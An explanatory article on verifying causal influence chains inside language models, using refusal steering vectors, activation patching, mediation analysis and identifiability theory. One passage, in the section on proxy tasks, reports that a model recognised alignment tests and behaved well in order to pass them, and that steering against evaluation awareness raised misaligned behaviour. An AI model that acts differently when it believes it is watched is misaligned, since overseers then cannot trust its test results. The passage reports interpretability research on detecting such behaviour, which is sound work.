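# Causal representation learning for verifying influence chains in model embeddings

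## What it means to verify an influence chain inside a model

Developers sometimes alter a large language model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal vectors while it runs or by training it further on new examples. Either intervention can produce the behaviour they want through a mechanism they did not intend. An influence chain is a sequence of internal variables, each causally affecting the next, that leads from an intervention to a behaviour. Verifying the chain means showing that the intervention produced the behaviour through those variables.

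"Influence chain" is a descriptive phrase, not the name of a field. The relevant work comes from two research communities. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks by studying their internal computations. Researchers in causal representation learning, a branch of statistics and machine learning, try to recover hidden causal variables from data in which those variables appear only mixed together.

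Suppose a developer's chat model answers too many dangerous requests, so the developer adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, and refusals rise. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) computes such a vector by subtracting the model's average internal vector over harmless instructions from its average over harmful ones. The rise in refusals has several possible explanations. The vector may have raised the model's internal estimate of how harmful a request is, leading to refusal just as a harmful request would. It may instead have made the opening words of a refusal more likely without changing that estimate. Or it may have made the model more sensitive to something that merely accompanies harm, such as the mention of particular demographic groups, an example given in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann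 and colleagues, 2024). That paper notes that refusals based on an underlying concept of toxicity would be much more likely to generalise safely.

Neither counting refusals nor reading them can separate these explanations. When Arditi and colleagues added their vector to one model and asked for the health benefits of yoga, the model produced a refusal that gave yoga's possible dangers as the reason. That text could result from a raised estimate of harm, or from the model starting a refusal and then completing it plausibly.

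Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one vector for harmfulness and a different one for refusal. Adding either raises refusals. To tell them apart, they asked the model whether a request could cause harm and had it answer "No" or "Certainly", as the companion post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* explains. For harmless requests, the harmfulness vector turned "No" into "Certainly", while the refusal vector mostly left "No" in place. The harmfulness vector's result is stronger evidence because "No" is also a typical refusal word, so a vector that promotes refusal words would favour it whatever the model's estimate of harm. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reports that what feeds into refusal may also vary between model families.

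### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. It is also called an embedding, although some authors use that word only for the vector that enters the first layer.

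In a transformer, the design behind most current chat models, each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out some rescaling, as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the activation after attention adds its output. Attention brings in information from other token positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. What a layer adds to it stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it, so a vector that a developer adds at layer 12 can reach the output by very many routes.

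A claim about "the model's activation" is incomplete without a layer and a token position, because different positions can hold different information. Zhao and colleagues found information about harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, and information about refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction.

Adding a vector v with strength α changes an activation from h to h + αv. Arditi and colleagues did this at one layer and at all token positions. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If that holds, adding the direction strengthens the concept, and the projection of an activation onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The weak version of the hypothesis covers only some concepts, while the strong version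 covers all of them, which would make an activation roughly a weighted sum of concept directions.

Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version of the hypothesis, because simple linear classifiers can read many concepts from activations and adding single directions often changes behaviour as expected. They also list counterexamples, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings. They caution that even where it works, a direction that produces refusals may not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

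### Causal graphs and interventions

A directed acyclic graph consists of points joined by arrows, and following the arrows never leads back to the same point. In a causal graph, each point is a variable, and an arrow from A to B means that A, called a parent of B, directly affects B. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which computes it from its parents and usually some random noise.

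Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, use a small example in which z₁ affects z₂, and both affect z₃:

z₃ = −3z₁ + 3z₂ + noise

Intervening on z₂ means setting its value from outside. This removes the equation for z₂ and the arrow from z₁ to z₂, but leaves every other equation unchanged. In do-operator notation, do(z₂ = 5) means that someone has set z₂ to 5, whereas z₂ = 5 alone means only that z₂ happened to take that value.

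Suppose z₂ equals z₁ plus noise, and both z₁ and this noise have mean zero and variance one. Someone who only observes the system finds that z₃ rises by 1.5 on average for each unit increase in z₂, because high values of z₂ tend to come with high values of z₁, which lower z₃. If they instead set z₂ by hand, they find that z₃ rises by 3 per unit.

In the same system, raising z₁ by one unit lowers z₃ by 3 along the direct arrow. It also raises z₂ by one unit, which raises z₃ by 3. The two influences cancel, so an experimenter who changed z₁ and looked only at z₃ would see no effect.

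### Total, direct and indirect effects

In that example z₂ is a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces some or all of its effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines how much of an effect passes through a mediator and how much goes around it. To apply these definitions to the refusal case, let X be 1 if the developer adds the vector and 0 if not, let Z be the model's internal estimate of harm, and let Y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if not. Z(1) is the value of Z with the vector, Z(0) is its value without the vector, and E is the average over requests.

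| Effect | Definition | In the refusal case |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] | Change in the refusal rate when the developer adds the vector |
| Controlled direct | E[Y(1, z)] − E[Y(0, z)] | The same change, with the estimate of harm fixed at a chosen level z throughout |
| Natural direct | E[Y(1, Z(0))] − E[Y(0)] | Vector present, but the estimate of harm held where it would be without it |
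| Natural indirect | E[Y(0, Z(1))] − E[Y(0)] | Vector absent, but the estimate of harm moved to where the vector would put it |

If the vector works as the developer intends, the natural indirect effect should be large and the natural direct effect small. The two add up to the total effect in a linear model, but they need not in other models. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which helps the patient only when aspirin is present. Without treatment the patient takes no aspirin, and the drug does nothing without aspirin, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is zero too, yet the treated patient recovers. In general, the total effect equals the natural direct effect of adding the treatment minus the natural indirect effect of removing it. Neural networks are not linear, so a developer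 who measures only the natural direct or indirect effect cannot obtain the other by subtracting it from the total effect.

In medicine, natural effects are hard to measure because they require knowing how the same patient would behave both with and without treatment. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, pointed out that neural networks avoid this problem because an experimenter can rerun the same sentence under any intervention. They applied Pearl's definitions to gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13.1. The total effect, defined as the proportional change in this ratio, was about 92.6.

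To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they left "nurse" in the sentence and gave the neuron the value it takes when the word is "man". They ran similar tests on attention heads, the units that make up an attention module. On one set of sentences, changing 10 heads in the small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all 144. The direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total effect. This surprised them because the model is nonlinear, and it isn't guaranteed to happen elsewhere.

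### Ablation and activation patching

Vig and colleagues used a form of activation patching on neurons. In activation patching, an experimenter replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and records the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the model's internal activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's output with the saved value. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark is in the prompt. The experimenter then repeats this for other components.

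Ablation is blunter than patching because it overwrites an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. An activation in the Colosseum run encodes many facts, including that the sentence is in English and that it concerns a location, and zeroing the activation destroys them all. Arditi and colleagues used a narrower version, directional ablation, which removes only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Patching from the Louvre run changes only what differs between the two prompts, so the result is easier to interpret but applies only to that contrast.

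The direction of the swap affects what the experimenter finds. In what Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, the experimenter copies activations from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt, to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, the experimenter copies activations from the corrupted run into the normal one, to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour depends on component C, which is active only when both A and B are. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so the experimenter finds both. Denoising A alone restores nothing, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, the experimenter finds both by denoising each in turn, but neither by noising each in turn, because the other acts as a backup. Real networks contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which other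 components compensated for about 70% of the effect of disabling one, so a component can look much less important than it normally is.

Ordinary patching also does not show which path the influence takes. A may affect C through B, or A may affect C directly while B only strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching A gives the same result in both cases because everything downstream recomputes. Path patching distinguishes the two cases by passing A's changed value to one chosen receiver while every other component still receives A's old value.

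For the refusal case, the decisive experiment is to run the model with the vector added, restore the estimate of harm to its value from a run without the vector, and see whether the refusals persist. This patching requires the experimenter to know where the network represents the estimate of harm, which is hard to find because concepts often do not line up with single neurons or other ready-made parts.

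### Recovering variables that nobody can see

Causal representation learning starts from that obstacle. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state its usual assumption: concept variables c, which a person could understand and imagine changing, produce observations x through an unknown mixing function g, so that

x = g(c)

The task is to recover c and the causal graph among its parts from x. Moran and Aragam illustrate this with microscope images of cells. A drug acts on features of the cell rather than on individual pixels, and each feature shows up in many pixels. In their basic version of the problem, the observations also contain noise, and the concepts obey a linear structural causal model, c = Ac + noise, where each nonzero entry of the matrix A is an arrow in the graph. Both g and A are unknown. When researchers apply this idea to a language model, x is an activation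 instead of an image, and the concept variables are quantities such as the harmfulness of the request.

The equation x = g(c) does not guarantee a unique choice of g and c. Suppose that two numbers, harmfulness and rudeness, account for a set of activations. Their sum and difference account for the same activations equally well, because the original pair can be calculated from them. Reproducing the activations therefore provides no basis for preferring either description. But the two descriptions imply different interventions. Raising harmfulness in the first leaves rudeness unchanged, while raising the sum and holding the difference fixed raises both harmfulness and rudeness.

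A quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions together determine it, either exactly or up to a stated ambiguity. Explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish form an equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues compare such explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, so they belong to the same class when looking and weighing are the only tests. A magnet separates them by adding a new kind of interaction, which more data of the same kind could not replace.

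Moran and Aragam distinguish two problems that can arise separately. The first is to determine the variables, usually up to permutation and rescaling, which means that their order and units stay unknown but they are no longer mixed together. The second is to determine the causal arrows between them. Even if harmfulness and rudeness are the right variables, a correlation between them fits an arrow in either direction. Graphs that imply the same statistical independences form a Markov equivalence class, and researchers cannot tell them apart from observational data alone. Researchers have to restrict the form of the model or collect richer data, typically under several different interventions, to narrow either ambiguity.

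### Two graphs that can disagree

The word "graph" has two meanings in this work. A concept graph describes how concepts depend on one another in data. A computational graph describes which parts of the network feed which others during a forward pass, a single run from input to output. An arrow in one graph may be missing or reversed in the other.

In an invented set of 1,000 requests, 400 of the 500 harmful requests mention a weapon, as do 50 of the 500 harmless ones. The writer's purpose comes first and shapes the wording, so the correct concept graph has an arrow from harmfulness to weapon words. But a network might detect weapon words at layer 5 and use them at layer 12 to estimate the probability of harm, in which case the arrow inside the network runs from weapon words to harmfulness. Its estimate should be about 0.89 for a request that mentions a weapon, since 400 of the 450 such requests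 are harmful, and about 0.18 for one that does not.

The two graphs predict different effects of an intervention. In the concept graph, changing harmfulness changes the wording. In the network, setting the estimate of harm at layer 12 does not affect the weapon detector at layer 5, because layer 5 is computed earlier, but setting the detector does change the estimate. A developer who treated the concept graph as a map of the network would wrongly expect setting the estimate to change the detector.

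An arrow can also appear in only one of the graphs. If harmful requests in some dataset tend to be rude because angry people write them, harmfulness and rudeness are correlated, and a method that does not account for anger may draw an arrow between them. The network might still estimate each from different words, without using either estimate to compute the other.

Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 1*, compares mechanistic interpretability with causal representation learning. In mechanistic interpretability, the graph of the transformer is given. Its arrows are certain, but its nodes are neurons, attention heads and vectors without agreed meanings, and researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the graph that accounts for a behaviour. In causal representation learning, the variables are unknown, and researchers have to establish both what they are and how they connect. Song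 proposes that an extracted feature corresponds to a causal variable and that patching corresponds to the do-operator. The correspondence for patching is sound, because patching sets an internal quantity from outside, but a study would have to show that an extracted feature corresponds to a causal variable. Joshi and colleagues object that a steering vector which reliably changes behaviour is useful for control, but that its success does not prove it matches a variable in the model's own computation.

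A claim about an influence chain requires meaningful variables and arrows between them that represent influences within the network's computation. An arrow from harmfulness to refusal in a concept graph is not enough, because the same arrow would appear in data from a model that refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones, even if the model's internal estimate of harm played no part in the extra refusals.

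## Stating what the test is meant to show

Before testing whether a steering vector raises refusals through the model's estimate of harm, a developer has to decide what result would show that it does. This decision requires a written statement with four parts. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The intervention class is the set of changes the developer may make to the model. The range of prompts is the set of inputs the conclusion should cover. The equivalence class is the set of explanations the test does not need to tell apart, because their differences don't matter for the developer's purpose.

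Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the estimand, the intervention class and the equivalence class behind every claim about a model's internals. They treat the range of prompts a claim covers as a problem of transportability, meaning whether a causal effect measured in one setting holds in another.

In the refusal case, the estimand can come from the decisive patching experiment:

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, Z(0))]

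The first term is the refusal rate with the vector. The second is the refusal rate with the vector and with the estimate of harm restored to its value without the vector. Suppose the model refuses 60% of requests without the vector, 90% with it, and 65% with the vector and the restored estimate. The vector then adds 30 percentage points, and restoring the estimate removes 25 of them. A developer who set a threshold beforehand of at least 20 points removed can't lower it after seeing the result.

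| Part of the statement | Example for the refusal vector |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Fall in the refusal rate when the developer restores the estimate of harm |
| Interventions | Adding αv at one named layer, for named values of α; overwriting the estimate of harm with its value from another run |
| Prompts | Single English requests from a named dataset, excluding jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals) |
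| Equivalence class | Any description of the activations that keeps the estimate of harm separate from the tendency to refuse |

Joshi and colleagues list four possible targets for an intervention: the prompt, the activations, a learned re-expression of the activations, and the weights. An effect found with one target may not hold for another. Further training changes the weights, so a developer who has verified the chain for a vector added to the activations has not verified it for a retrained model, even if both models refuse equally often.

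### Refusal on Pearl's ladder

Pearl's causal ladder sorts questions into three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher rung. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example for each rung. Let x be the prompt, h the activation at a chosen layer, and y the outcome, 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

An association question asks whether activations predict refusals in ordinary runs:

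p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

Even if an outside classifier can read refusal from a layer's embedding h, that layer may not compute refusal, and the model may not use the information there. An earlier layer might hold some other concept that affects both h and refusal. The classifier might also have memorised its training examples. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments in which classifiers of this kind reached high accuracy on random labels.

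An intervention question asks what happens when the developer replaces h with a chosen value h* and lets the rest of the network run. The comparison is between

p(y | do(h := h*)) and p(y)

For steering, h* is h + αv, and the developer measures how the refusal rate varies with α. A difference in the refusal rate shows that changing this layer changes refusals under the tested conditions. It does not show that the layer is the only mechanism of refusal or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks.

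A counterfactual question concerns one run that has already happened. Suppose the model complied with a harmful request x₀ because of a jailbreak. The developer looks for an activation h* that would have led to a refusal on that same prompt:

y(x₀; h ← h*) = 1

Finding such a change shows that it would have caused a refusal in this run. Extending the result to other prompts requires further assumptions about what they share with x₀.

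A claim can fail even when its evidence comes from the right rung of the causal ladder. If disabling a group of components stops refusals, that is interventional evidence for a causal claim, but a different group might pass the same test. Joshi and colleagues call this an identification gap, as distinct from a rung mismatch, where the type of evidence is too weak for the claim. Steering leaves the same gap, because a vector that controls refusals may mix several concepts. To argue that the vector matches a real variable in the computation, they would want it to work on other kinds of prompt, act within a restricted part of activation space, and combine as predicted with interventions elsewhere in the network.

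### How much ambiguity a task can tolerate

A developer doesn't always need to recover every concept separately. Joshi and colleagues match three tasks to the weakest identification that they expect to suffice:

| Task | Equivalence class | Ambiguity that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | Affine | Any invertible linear mixing of the concepts, plus a constant shift |
| Steering | Blockwise | Mixing within a group of related concepts, but not between groups |
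| Knowledge editing (changing one stored fact) | Elementwise | Order and scale of the concepts, with no mixing |

Suppose again that a method recovers only the sum s and the difference d of harmfulness and rudeness, which is an affine ambiguity. This ambiguity doesn't affect a classifier that flags requests with harmfulness above 0.5, because harmfulness is (s + d)/2 and the rule becomes s + d > 1. It does affect steering, because raising s alone raises both harmfulness and rudeness. Blockwise identification would prevent this by putting the two concepts in different groups, but it could still leave aspects of harmfulness mixed, such as how severe the harm is and how likely it is.

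These pairings are a proposal. According to Joshi and colleagues, which class is the weakest that suffices for reliable steering is an open research question, and they report no experiment that settles it.

Verifying an influence chain can require more than steering does. If the estimate of harm and the tendency to refuse are in the same recovered group, a developer who restores the whole group also restores the tendency to refuse. The extra refusals would then disappear even if the vector had not changed the estimate of harm, and the chain would pass a test that it should fail. The equivalence class must therefore keep apart any two variables that are separate links in the chain.

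### Two audits of published claims

Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to see how closely researchers match their wording to their evidence. They scored each claim twice on the ladder, once for what the method can establish and once for what the wording suggests. In 53.5% of the claims that received both scores (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%), the wording could be read as claiming more than the method supports. Most of these claims were one rung too high, typically a patching result presented as "the circuit" for a behaviour. In 12.4% of claims the wording was two rungs too high, as when a paper reports that a classifier can read a property and concludes that the model "encodes" it.

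The figure depends heavily on how the annotators read a few common words. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main scores under human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then scored the same claims from a fixed prompt. In that second round, the models rated between 34% and 66% of the claims as overstated, with Opus 4.5 at 42%. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.66 for the strength of the method and 0.56 for the strength of the wording, the latter below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Agreement on how confident to be in a score was only 0.11, so although Opus 4.5 was less confident about claims with larger gaps in the main scoring, this pattern may be specific to that model.

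The paper also classes "encodes" inconsistently, as a counterfactual claim in its instructions to annotators and as a claim of association in its closing checklist for researchers. A classifier study that uses the word would overclaim by two rungs under the instructions but not under the checklist. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that rested only on conventional verbs or on the word "the", the share fell to 47%. They present the audit as a measure of how readers could misread the wording, and warn against using it as evidence that the findings are unreliable. As a measure of possible misreading, "roughly half" is a reasonable but imprecise summary.

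In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether ten well-known papers discussed their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a result to single out the proposed cause. No paper had a section devoted to these assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. None tested whether its assumptions could be false, although three included a partial check.

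Lin and Liu then had two people code a larger sample of 30 papers, and again found no dedicated section. This result adds little, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where no such section would appear. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all, with a Cohen's kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.26. The first audit included a search of the main text, but it had only one coder and a sample that Lin and Liu chose deliberately, so it cannot show how common the omission is across the field.

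Lin and Liu's more useful point is that "Validation is not identification." A validation metric measures how well a proposed mechanism performs in a test, for example how far the output moves after a patch. Good performance alone is no reason to prefer that mechanism over another that would have performed equally well. By their count, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers offered a validation metric as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two. The count varies with how strictly the coders' disagreements are resolved.

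In the refusal example, the 25 points that disappear are a validation result. Three assumptions, adapted from those Lin and Liu list for patching, turn it into evidence for the chain:

- The numbers that the developer restored carry the estimate of harm and nothing else that affects refusal.
- Restoring them does not switch on a route to the output that is normally dormant.
- The measure of refusal picks out real refusals, rather than, say, any answer that opens with an apology.

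Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy used to identify the cause, and number their assumptions in the main text. For each core assumption, authors would provide a test, analyze what changes if it fails, or state what finding would count against it. They would also discuss how their conclusions would change if key assumptions were false. The proposal is modeled on econometrics, where economists still disagree about causes but are expected to argue about stated assumptions.

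One objection is that interpretability is engineering and need not meet the standards of causal science. Lin and Liu answer that engineers can avoid the requirement by describing their results without causal language. A developer who says that a vector works through the estimate of harm cannot do this, because that claim is causal even if its purpose is practical. Lin and Liu give more weight to the worry that authors would fill such sections with boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to check that the assumptions have substance.

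### Rerunning a model to answer a counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Their reason comes from Pearl's three-step method for answering a counterfactual. The researcher first infers the hidden circumstances behind what actually happened (abduction). For a patient who recovered after taking a drug, these might include genetics and diet. The researcher then changes the variable of interest, and finally predicts the outcome with the hidden circumstances held fixed. They argue that activation patching carries out only the second step, because it lacks a structural model for the other two.

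This is too strong for a single forward pass, which, as Vig and colleagues noted, researchers can rerun under any intervention. Once the weights and the prompt are fixed, the network computes every activation and output probability by known equations, apart from small numerical differences between hardware runs, so there is nothing hidden to infer. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) states that without hidden states or noise, counterfactual reasoning reduces to interventional reasoning. For example, a researcher can find out what a model would have answered if its layer 5 activation had come from another prompt by patching in that activation and running the model. The annotator instructions in Joshi and colleagues' audit place patching on a single prompt on the counterfactual rung.

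Generated text is harder, because the model usually draws each token at random from its output probabilities. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, separate the random part from the rest:

next token = the w with the largest ℓ(w) + U(w)

Here ℓ(w) is the score the network gives token w, and U(w) is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, which reproduces the model's usual sampling probabilities. Fixing the noise determines the whole text. A researcher can then edit the network and replay the same noise to see how that particular text would have changed. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) points out that exact answers require a record of the noise from the original run. Without that record, a researcher can draw noise values consistent with the observed text, which gives a range of possible answers.

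The answer also depends on how the sampler uses random numbers. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.5, or 0.7 with a vector added, and that the sampler draws a number u between 0 and 1. If it refuses when u is below 0.5 without the vector and below 0.7 with it, the vector changes the outcome in 20% of runs, always from compliance to refusal. If it instead refused when u was above 0.3 with the vector, the probabilities would be the same, but the outcome would change in 80% of runs, including 30% where a refusal would become compliance. Refusal rates cannot distinguish these samplers. A developer who runs the model can check which one it uses, though the difference doesn't matter if they only need the average effect.

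Rerunning the model therefore shows what an edit to an activation does on a given prompt, but not whether the edit changed the named concept and nothing else. The network's equations are known, so a rerun can answer "What if layer 5 had held these numbers?" Answering "What if the model had judged the request more harmful?" also requires knowing which numbers represent that judgement. Many different edits might raise the estimate of harm, each with its own side effects. Joshi and colleagues are right about questions of this kind, though the obstacle is identifying the concept, not repeating the run.

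Ravfogel and colleagues found that supposedly narrow edits have side effects. They altered models in several ways, including steering them towards honesty or a different gender and editing a stored fact to place the Louvre in Rome. For each altered model, they took 500 continuations that the original model had generated from the openings of Wikipedia sentences, inferred the sampling noise, and replayed it in the altered model. The passages were chosen at random, so a precise edit should have left nearly all of them unchanged. Even the fact edits, which did best, changed the text by about 10% to 15%, measured by how much editing it takes to turn one version into the other.

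These distances partly reflect accumulated errors. One different token alters the context for everything after it, so a small change inside the model can lead to a large change in the text. But the edits were also imprecise on the subject they targeted. Of 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, the altered model changed the location to Rome in 54.6% and left it as Paris in the rest. In one of the changed sentences, the museum's founding date also went from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope.

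### Proxy tasks as an alternative standard

Some researchers doubt that developers need to identify internal variables. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explains why it stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for a larger goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would persuade the researchers that they had made progress toward that goal.

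Nanda and colleagues argue that an intervention can be useful before researchers fully understand the mechanism. Their leading example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had built the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and only partly understood what was happening inside the model. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many candidate features, did no better despite years of research.

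The rise from 0% to 8% could have occurred because subtracting the vector revealed the bad behaviour or because it caused it. In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues consider the second possibility, which could arise if the vector contained concepts related to misalignment. They do not think this happened, but they call it an important confounder to check.

Joshi and colleagues base their reply on this kind of ambiguity. They argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. As an example, they cite classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features and failed when the data changed. In their view, the training data did not determine which features should generalise.

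The two positions are closer than this exchange suggests. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception, so they advise researchers to test on other kinds of data. They also accept predictions about a mechanism as proxy tasks. For example, if a single direction mediates refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review, supports the pragmatic approach but objects that the approach gives researchers no way to notice when a proxy has stopped tracking its goal. Joshi and colleagues say that stating the identification assumptions would help, because researchers would know which condition to check, but they concede that nobody has tested whether their framework predicts failures in advance.

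The refusal rate may be an adequate proxy for a developer who only wants more refusals on requests like those already tested. Verifying an influence chain requires a task on which the rival explanations predict different results, such as asking the model whether a request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did.

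## When hidden variables can be recovered from data at all

To restore the estimate of harm, a developer first has to find it among the thousands of numbers in an activation. Ordinary data alone are not enough to locate it. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that if an unrestricted nonlinear function mixes independent hidden variables, many different sets of variables explain the observed data equally well. Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result in 2019 for networks that try to separate such variables without labels. Joshi and colleagues apply both results to language models. A sparse autoencoder's features may be easy to interpret, but without further assumptions they are one of many sets that would fit the activations.

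### Why a rotation leaves no trace

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent hidden variables, each with a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Rotating them by an angle θ gives

u₁ = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ

u₂ = −z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

Both u₁ and u₂ have variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and their covariance is −sin θ cos θ + sin θ cos θ = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. If a mixing function g turns z into the observed vector x, then a function that undoes the rotation and then applies g turns u into the same x. No dataset of x, however large, can distinguish the two pairs. At 45°, u₁ and u₂ are the rescaled sum and difference of z₁ and z₂, so the two pairs imply different interventions, as they did for harmfulness and rudeness.

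If the mixing is linear, this problem is specific to Gaussian variables. Two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45° gives a diamond, where the value of one coordinate limits the other, so the rotated variables are no longer independent. A method that searches for independent coordinates can therefore find the original axes. Moran and Aragam describe another solution, which assumes that each hidden variable has at least two "anchor features", observed quantities that depend on that variable alone.

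If the mixing function can be any nonlinear function, independent hidden variables can't be recovered from the mixed data alone, whatever continuous distribution they have. For example, a function can turn each of two independent uniform variables into a Gaussian, rotate the pair, and map the results back to the original range. The two new variables are also independent and uniform, but each is a mixture of both originals.

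Causal links between the hidden variables add another ambiguity. A structural causal model computes its variables from independent noise terms, so a model that uses those noise terms as its hidden variables can produce the same data. Its mixing function includes the effects of the causal links, and its graph has no arrows. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "spurious ICA solution", after independent component analysis, which searches for independent coordinates.

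### What an intervention reveals about an arrow

Even when the variables are visible, ordinary data can leave the direction of an arrow open. Suppose z₁ has variance 1 and affects z₂:

z₂ = z₁ + noise, where the noise has variance 1

Then z₂ has variance 2, and the covariance of the two is 1. The reversed model

z₁ = 0.5·z₂ + noise, where the noise has variance 0.5

gives the same numbers if z₂ has variance 2. The variance of z₁ is 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 1, and the covariance is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the variables are Gaussian with mean zero, these numbers fix the whole distribution, so the two models are indistinguishable.

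Now suppose an experimenter raises the variance of z₁ to 4. The variance of z₂ becomes 5 and the covariance becomes 4. The coefficient for predicting z₂ from z₁ is still 4/4 = 1, but the coefficient for predicting z₁ from z₂ rises from 0.5 to 4/5 = 0.8. In the forward model, only the variance of z₁ has changed. In the reversed model, the variance of z₂, the coefficient and the noise variance would all have had to change, which no intervention on a single variable could cause. The intervention therefore reveals the direction, provided it changed only one variable's equation.

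Hiding the variables removes this advantage, as an example from Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, shows. Let z₁ = −z₂ + e, where z₂ and e are independent with variance 1, and suppose the experimenter sees only

x₁ = −2z₁ + 2z₂

x₂ = 2z₁ − z₂

An intervention then cuts the variance of z₂ to 1/4. Substituting for z₁ turns the equations into x₁ = −2e + 4z₂ and x₂ = 2e − 3z₂. These also describe a model whose hidden variables are e and z₂, with no arrow between them. The two models give the same distribution of x₁ and x₂ before and after the intervention. In both, the variance of x₁ falls from 20 to 8. As in the visible case, the experimenter changed the variance of the cause, but here the result does not even show whether there is an arrow. The experimenter would need a second intervention, on z₁.

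### Labels, time and paired examples

A label or other auxiliary variable attached to each observation can help rule out the false solutions. The hidden variables must be independent of one another within each label, and their distributions must differ between labels. In the rotation example, suppose z₁ has variance 1 under label A and 4 under label B, while z₂ always has variance 1. After a 45° rotation, the variables are uncorrelated under A but have a covariance of −1.5 under B. Only the variables along the original axes are independent under both labels.

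*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) lists a theorem by Khemakhem and colleagues that assumes the hidden variables are independent within each label. Under this assumption, the variables can be recovered up to order and scale from any smooth invertible mixing, if the labels change their distributions in enough different ways. But variables that are independent within each label cannot directly affect one another, so this approach cannot show that harmfulness directly affects refusal.

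In time-series data, the past can replace the label. Theorems for this setting typically assume that hidden variables affect each other only from one time step to the next, so time order gives the direction of every causal arrow. Effects faster than one time step violate the basic form of this assumption. The theorems usually guarantee that the variables can be recovered up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each one. Researchers have adapted one such theorem to language models by treating earlier tokens as the past.

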